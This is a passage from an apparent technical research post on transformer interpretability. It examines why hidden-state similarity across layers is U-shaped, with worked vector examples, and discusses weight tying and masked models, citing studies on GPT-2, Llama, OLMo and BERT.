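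GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates before computing its length, so adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect on the output. The addition can still change the cosine between two vectors before normalisation. For example, adding 3 to each coordinate of (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) raises their cosine from −1 to 0.86. The Llama and Qwen models use a version of normalisation that skips this subtraction.

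The late rise in GPT-2 looks much like the worked example. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it comes from three dimensions, and that zeroing the dimensions that dominate the final layer's cosine barely changes the predicted probabilities. The states therefore become more similar without their predictions converging. The fall in Llama's cross-language similarity suggests that a universal component of this kind matters less there, so the late rises in the two models may have different causes.

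### Approaching is different from returning

A state approaches the output if it gets closer to its final position or to the output vectors. It returns only if it also gets closer to where it was in the early layers. Similarity between inputs can't distinguish approaching from returning, because inputs can be similar in one way in the early layers and in a different way in the late layers.

Suppose all early states share a vector A and all late states share a vector B. Let E, M and P be the vectors specific to one question at the early, middle and late stages, representing its wording, meaning and predicted token. All five vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and E, M and P are different for every question.

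| Depth | State | Cosine with another question's state | Cosine with its own early state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2A + E | 0.8 | 1 |
| Middle | A + 2M | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Late | 2B + P | 0.8 | 0 |

The similarity between questions is U-shaped across layers, but each state moves steadily away from its starting point. To show a return, researchers would need to compare layers with one another and find that late states resemble early ones more than middle states do.

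Jiang and colleagues made this comparison for every pair of layers in DeiT-S, a small image transformer, which they trained on two collections of labelled images. The cosine between two layers' states for the same image was higher when the layers were closer together. States from distant layers were almost perpendicular on average, and similarity to the early layers did not increase in the late layers.

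Their theoretical explanation is less useful here, because it assumes that a state moves in a straight line from its first position to its last:

h(x) = (1 − x) · h(0) + x · h(1)

Here x is the relative depth. If the starting and final states are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine with the starting state is 1, 0.95, 0.71, 0.32 and 0 at depths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A straight path never turns back, so assuming one rules out a return in advance. The evidence against a return comes from the measured similarities.

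Those measurements come from DeiT-S, which takes in pieces of an image and outputs a category. Its input and output have no vocabulary in common, so there is little reason to expect its late layers to return to one. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches captions with images, but that encoder doesn't predict words either.

Subtracting the mean state at each layer, as in the DeiT-S analysis, would also hide a return of the shared component, which determines the average similarity between inputs. For example, let each state in the first and last layers be 2A plus a vector specific to that input and layer, where A is the shared component. If all these vectors have unit length and are orthogonal to one another, the raw cosine between an input's first and last states is 0.8, but after centring it is 0.

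Belrose and colleagues measured a gradual drift in Pythia 12B, but they used covariance matrices, which also exclude the mean. Both results count against late states returning to the early arrangement of inputs, but neither tests whether the shared component returns. The cosine between the mean states of an early layer and a late layer would test that.

Jiang and colleagues' results for larger language models concern how states approach the final output. In a 28-layer and a 32-layer Llama 3 model, they found "saturation events", in which the logit lens's top token matches the model's final choice from some layer onward. To explain these events, they prove that the probability of the right answer rises as a state becomes more similar to its final state, under an assumption called neural collapse. This assumption requires the output vectors to be at equal angles and as far apart as possible,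 so the number of dimensions must be at least the number of tokens minus one. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions, so the theorem can't apply literally to its vocabulary, though the events themselves are easy to observe.

### One matrix or two

Moving toward the output vectors could also be a return to the input vectors, depending on how the two are related. Press and Wolf introduced weight tying, which uses one matrix for both, in 2017. It improved the predictions of the recurrent networks they tested and reduced the number of parameters. Models in the same family can differ in whether they tie weights. Llama 3 has separate matrices, but *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 among the models that tie them.

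In an untied model, a state can approach the output vectors without getting closer to the input vectors. Besides the OLMo model described earlier, Lopardo and colleagues measured Pythia-2.8B, where the mean cosine between a token's input and output vectors is −0.001. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the two models in which Shao and colleagues found the U, is also untied. If its two matrices are also unrelated, approaching the output vectors wouldn't by itself bring its late states back to the input vectors.

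#### Why tying doesn't join the two ends

Tied weights give each token the same input and output vector, but the model takes in the current token and predicts the next one. In "The capital of France is", the state at the last position starts as the vector for "is" and should lead to the prediction "Paris". If the state returned to its starting point, the model would most likely predict "is" again, because a vector usually has a higher dot product with itself than with other vectors of similar length. Text rarely repeats a word immediately, so training discourages a return to the starting vector.

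nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* describes this as a deadline, because the longer a state looks like the current token, the fewer layers remain to turn it into the next one. The post also considers whether a state could do both at once. The vector for "plasma" might double as a guess about which words follow "plasma", so the model could keep the word without appearing to predict it. If so, the early readouts should have looked like simple guesses at the next word, but many were nonsense, such as "Garland", and nostalgebraist was not convinced.

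A weaker kind of return is still possible in a tied model. If all the token vectors share a large component, states in the first layers would inherit it from their input tokens, and late layers could add it back. In the two-token example, the shared component of the output vectors is (0, 1), and moving a state in that direction doesn't change the softmax output. Similarity between inputs could then be high at both ends because of the shared component, even if no state had returned to its own token and the component carried no information about the next word.

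#### Which end shapes the shared matrix

Lopardo and colleagues' results suggest that tying the input and output matrices makes the input vectors more like output vectors. After the best linear map, the tied OLMo-1B matrix has a mean cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's output vectors and 0.525 with its input vectors. Comparing tied GPT-Neo-2.7B with untied Pythia-2.8B in the same way gives 0.637 for the output vectors and 0.507 for the input vectors. When the team trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch, about 70% of the training signal to the shared matrix came from its output role during the first 1,000 steps.

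They also multiplied the training signal from the input role by five to test whether this imbalance was the cause. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied input vectors rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the untied output vectors fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are very small and come from a single run of each version.

The tuned lens's predictions from the earliest states are further from the final output in the tied OLMo-1B than in the untied one, even though the tied model's states start out as output vectors. At the input, the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final output is about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one, and the gap between the models narrows only gradually with depth. A token's starting vector identifies the token in either model, so the gap probably reflects how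 the vectors are arranged more than what information they contain.

The OLMo comparison isn't a perfect control because the two models were trained on different versions of the dataset. Lopardo and colleagues also found higher early divergence in the tied model of two other pairs, GPT-Neo-2.7B with Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-8B, though the models in each pair differ in other ways too.

### Masked models do return

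The training of masked language models, such as BERT, favors a return to the input token. These models are trained to recover hidden or replaced words using the text on both sides. For an unaltered word, the correct output is the word itself.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, compared this kind of training with ordinary left-to-right prediction. They gave six-layer models the same architecture, training text and starting weights, so that only the training task differed. At each layer, they took the states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters. They then calculated the mutual information between a state's cluster c and its token t:

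I = Σ p(t, c) log [p(t, c) / (p(t) p(c))]

This is zero if the cluster reveals nothing about the token, and it increases as the cluster identifies the token more reliably.

In the left-to-right model, information about the current token fell steadily with depth while information about the next token grew. In the masked model, information about the current token fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers. A second test, which checked how often a state's nearest neighbours came from the same word, gave almost the same curves.

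The masked model's late states approach the token it has to predict, so they return to the input token only when the two are the same. Voita and colleagues also looked at positions where a random word had replaced the original and the model had to predict the original. At these positions, information about the input token fell with depth, while information about the original word rose.

A model's states can also return to the vocabulary without producing a U-shaped similarity curve. In Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements, the average similarity between random tokens in BERT starts near zero and ends much higher, despite a fall at the last layer. If BERT rebuilds its input tokens as Voita and colleagues' smaller model does, the final fall makes sense, because states approaching different words should become less similar. GPT-2 does show a U from layer 1 onwards, although its training doesn't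 reward rebuilding the current token.

Newer left-to-right models may not lose the current token as steadily as the 2019 model did. Rizwan and colleagues found that the token became somewhat easier to recover in the later layers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Both families tie their embeddings, meaning they use the same vectors for input and output, and the probe compares states with the input vectors. The recovery could therefore come partly from late states becoming easier to match with those vectors, without the model rebuilding the token. Running the probe on untied models would test this.

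Late states still carry a lot of information about the current word. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the current word explains 19% to 38% of the variance in last-layer states across six left-to-right models. We would expect some of this from prediction alone, since the current word helps determine the next one.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

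The simplest control is to separate pairs of prompts with the same predicted next token from pairs with different ones. Shao and colleagues' average mixes the two groups, and plotting them separately would require no further measurements except the model's predictions. If similarity rises late only for pairs with the same predicted token, that would suggest the answer format is the cause. If it rises just as much for pairs with different tokens, the cause must be something broader, such as the output language, a preference for common words or a neutral direction.

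Removing particular directions would narrow down those broader causes. Centring over the same prompts isn't enough, because it flattens the average whatever the cause. A better approach is to remove one candidate at a time from the normalised final-layer states and recompute the similarity:

- the average output vector
- the direction along which output vectors vary most closely with token frequency
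- the directions that change all the logits by nearly the same amount

Removing the same directions at earlier layers can then show where each component grows. If removing the neutral directions eliminates the rise, the rise is weak evidence of which words the model will produce. In the closest existing experiment, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the five dimensions that contributed most to the cosine, which kept the average similarity low in every layer. But they chose those dimensions by their effect on the cosine, so the result doesn't show what the dimensions encode, such as frequency or language.

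To test for a return, researchers would need two models that differ only in whether their embeddings are tied. For each model, they would plot the similarity between inputs and the similarity of each layer to the input layer, and compute the cosine between the early and late mean states. If a component shared by the token vectors causes the U, the early and late means should be much more alike in the tied model. If both models show a similar late rise but the early and late means are not alike in either, that would count against a return.

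Lopardo and colleagues used OLMo models that are close to such a pair, but they compared the models' matrices and tuned-lens predictions, not the similarity between inputs. They cite a 2024 study by Machina and Mercer, which found that the untied Pythia models were less anisotropic than tied models, meaning their states were less concentrated in a few directions. This suggests that tying may affect the overall level of similarity, though Pythia also differs from the tied models in other ways.

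Training can also change the depth at which a model approaches its output. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a loss that trained every layer, not just the last, to predict the next word through the same unembedding matrix. The intermediate layers then predicted text more accurately than those of a normally fine-tuned GPT-2. If approaching the output causes the late rise, similarity between inputs should start to rise at an earlier layer in the altered model. If the rise starts at the same layer as before, something else in the last layers probably causes it.
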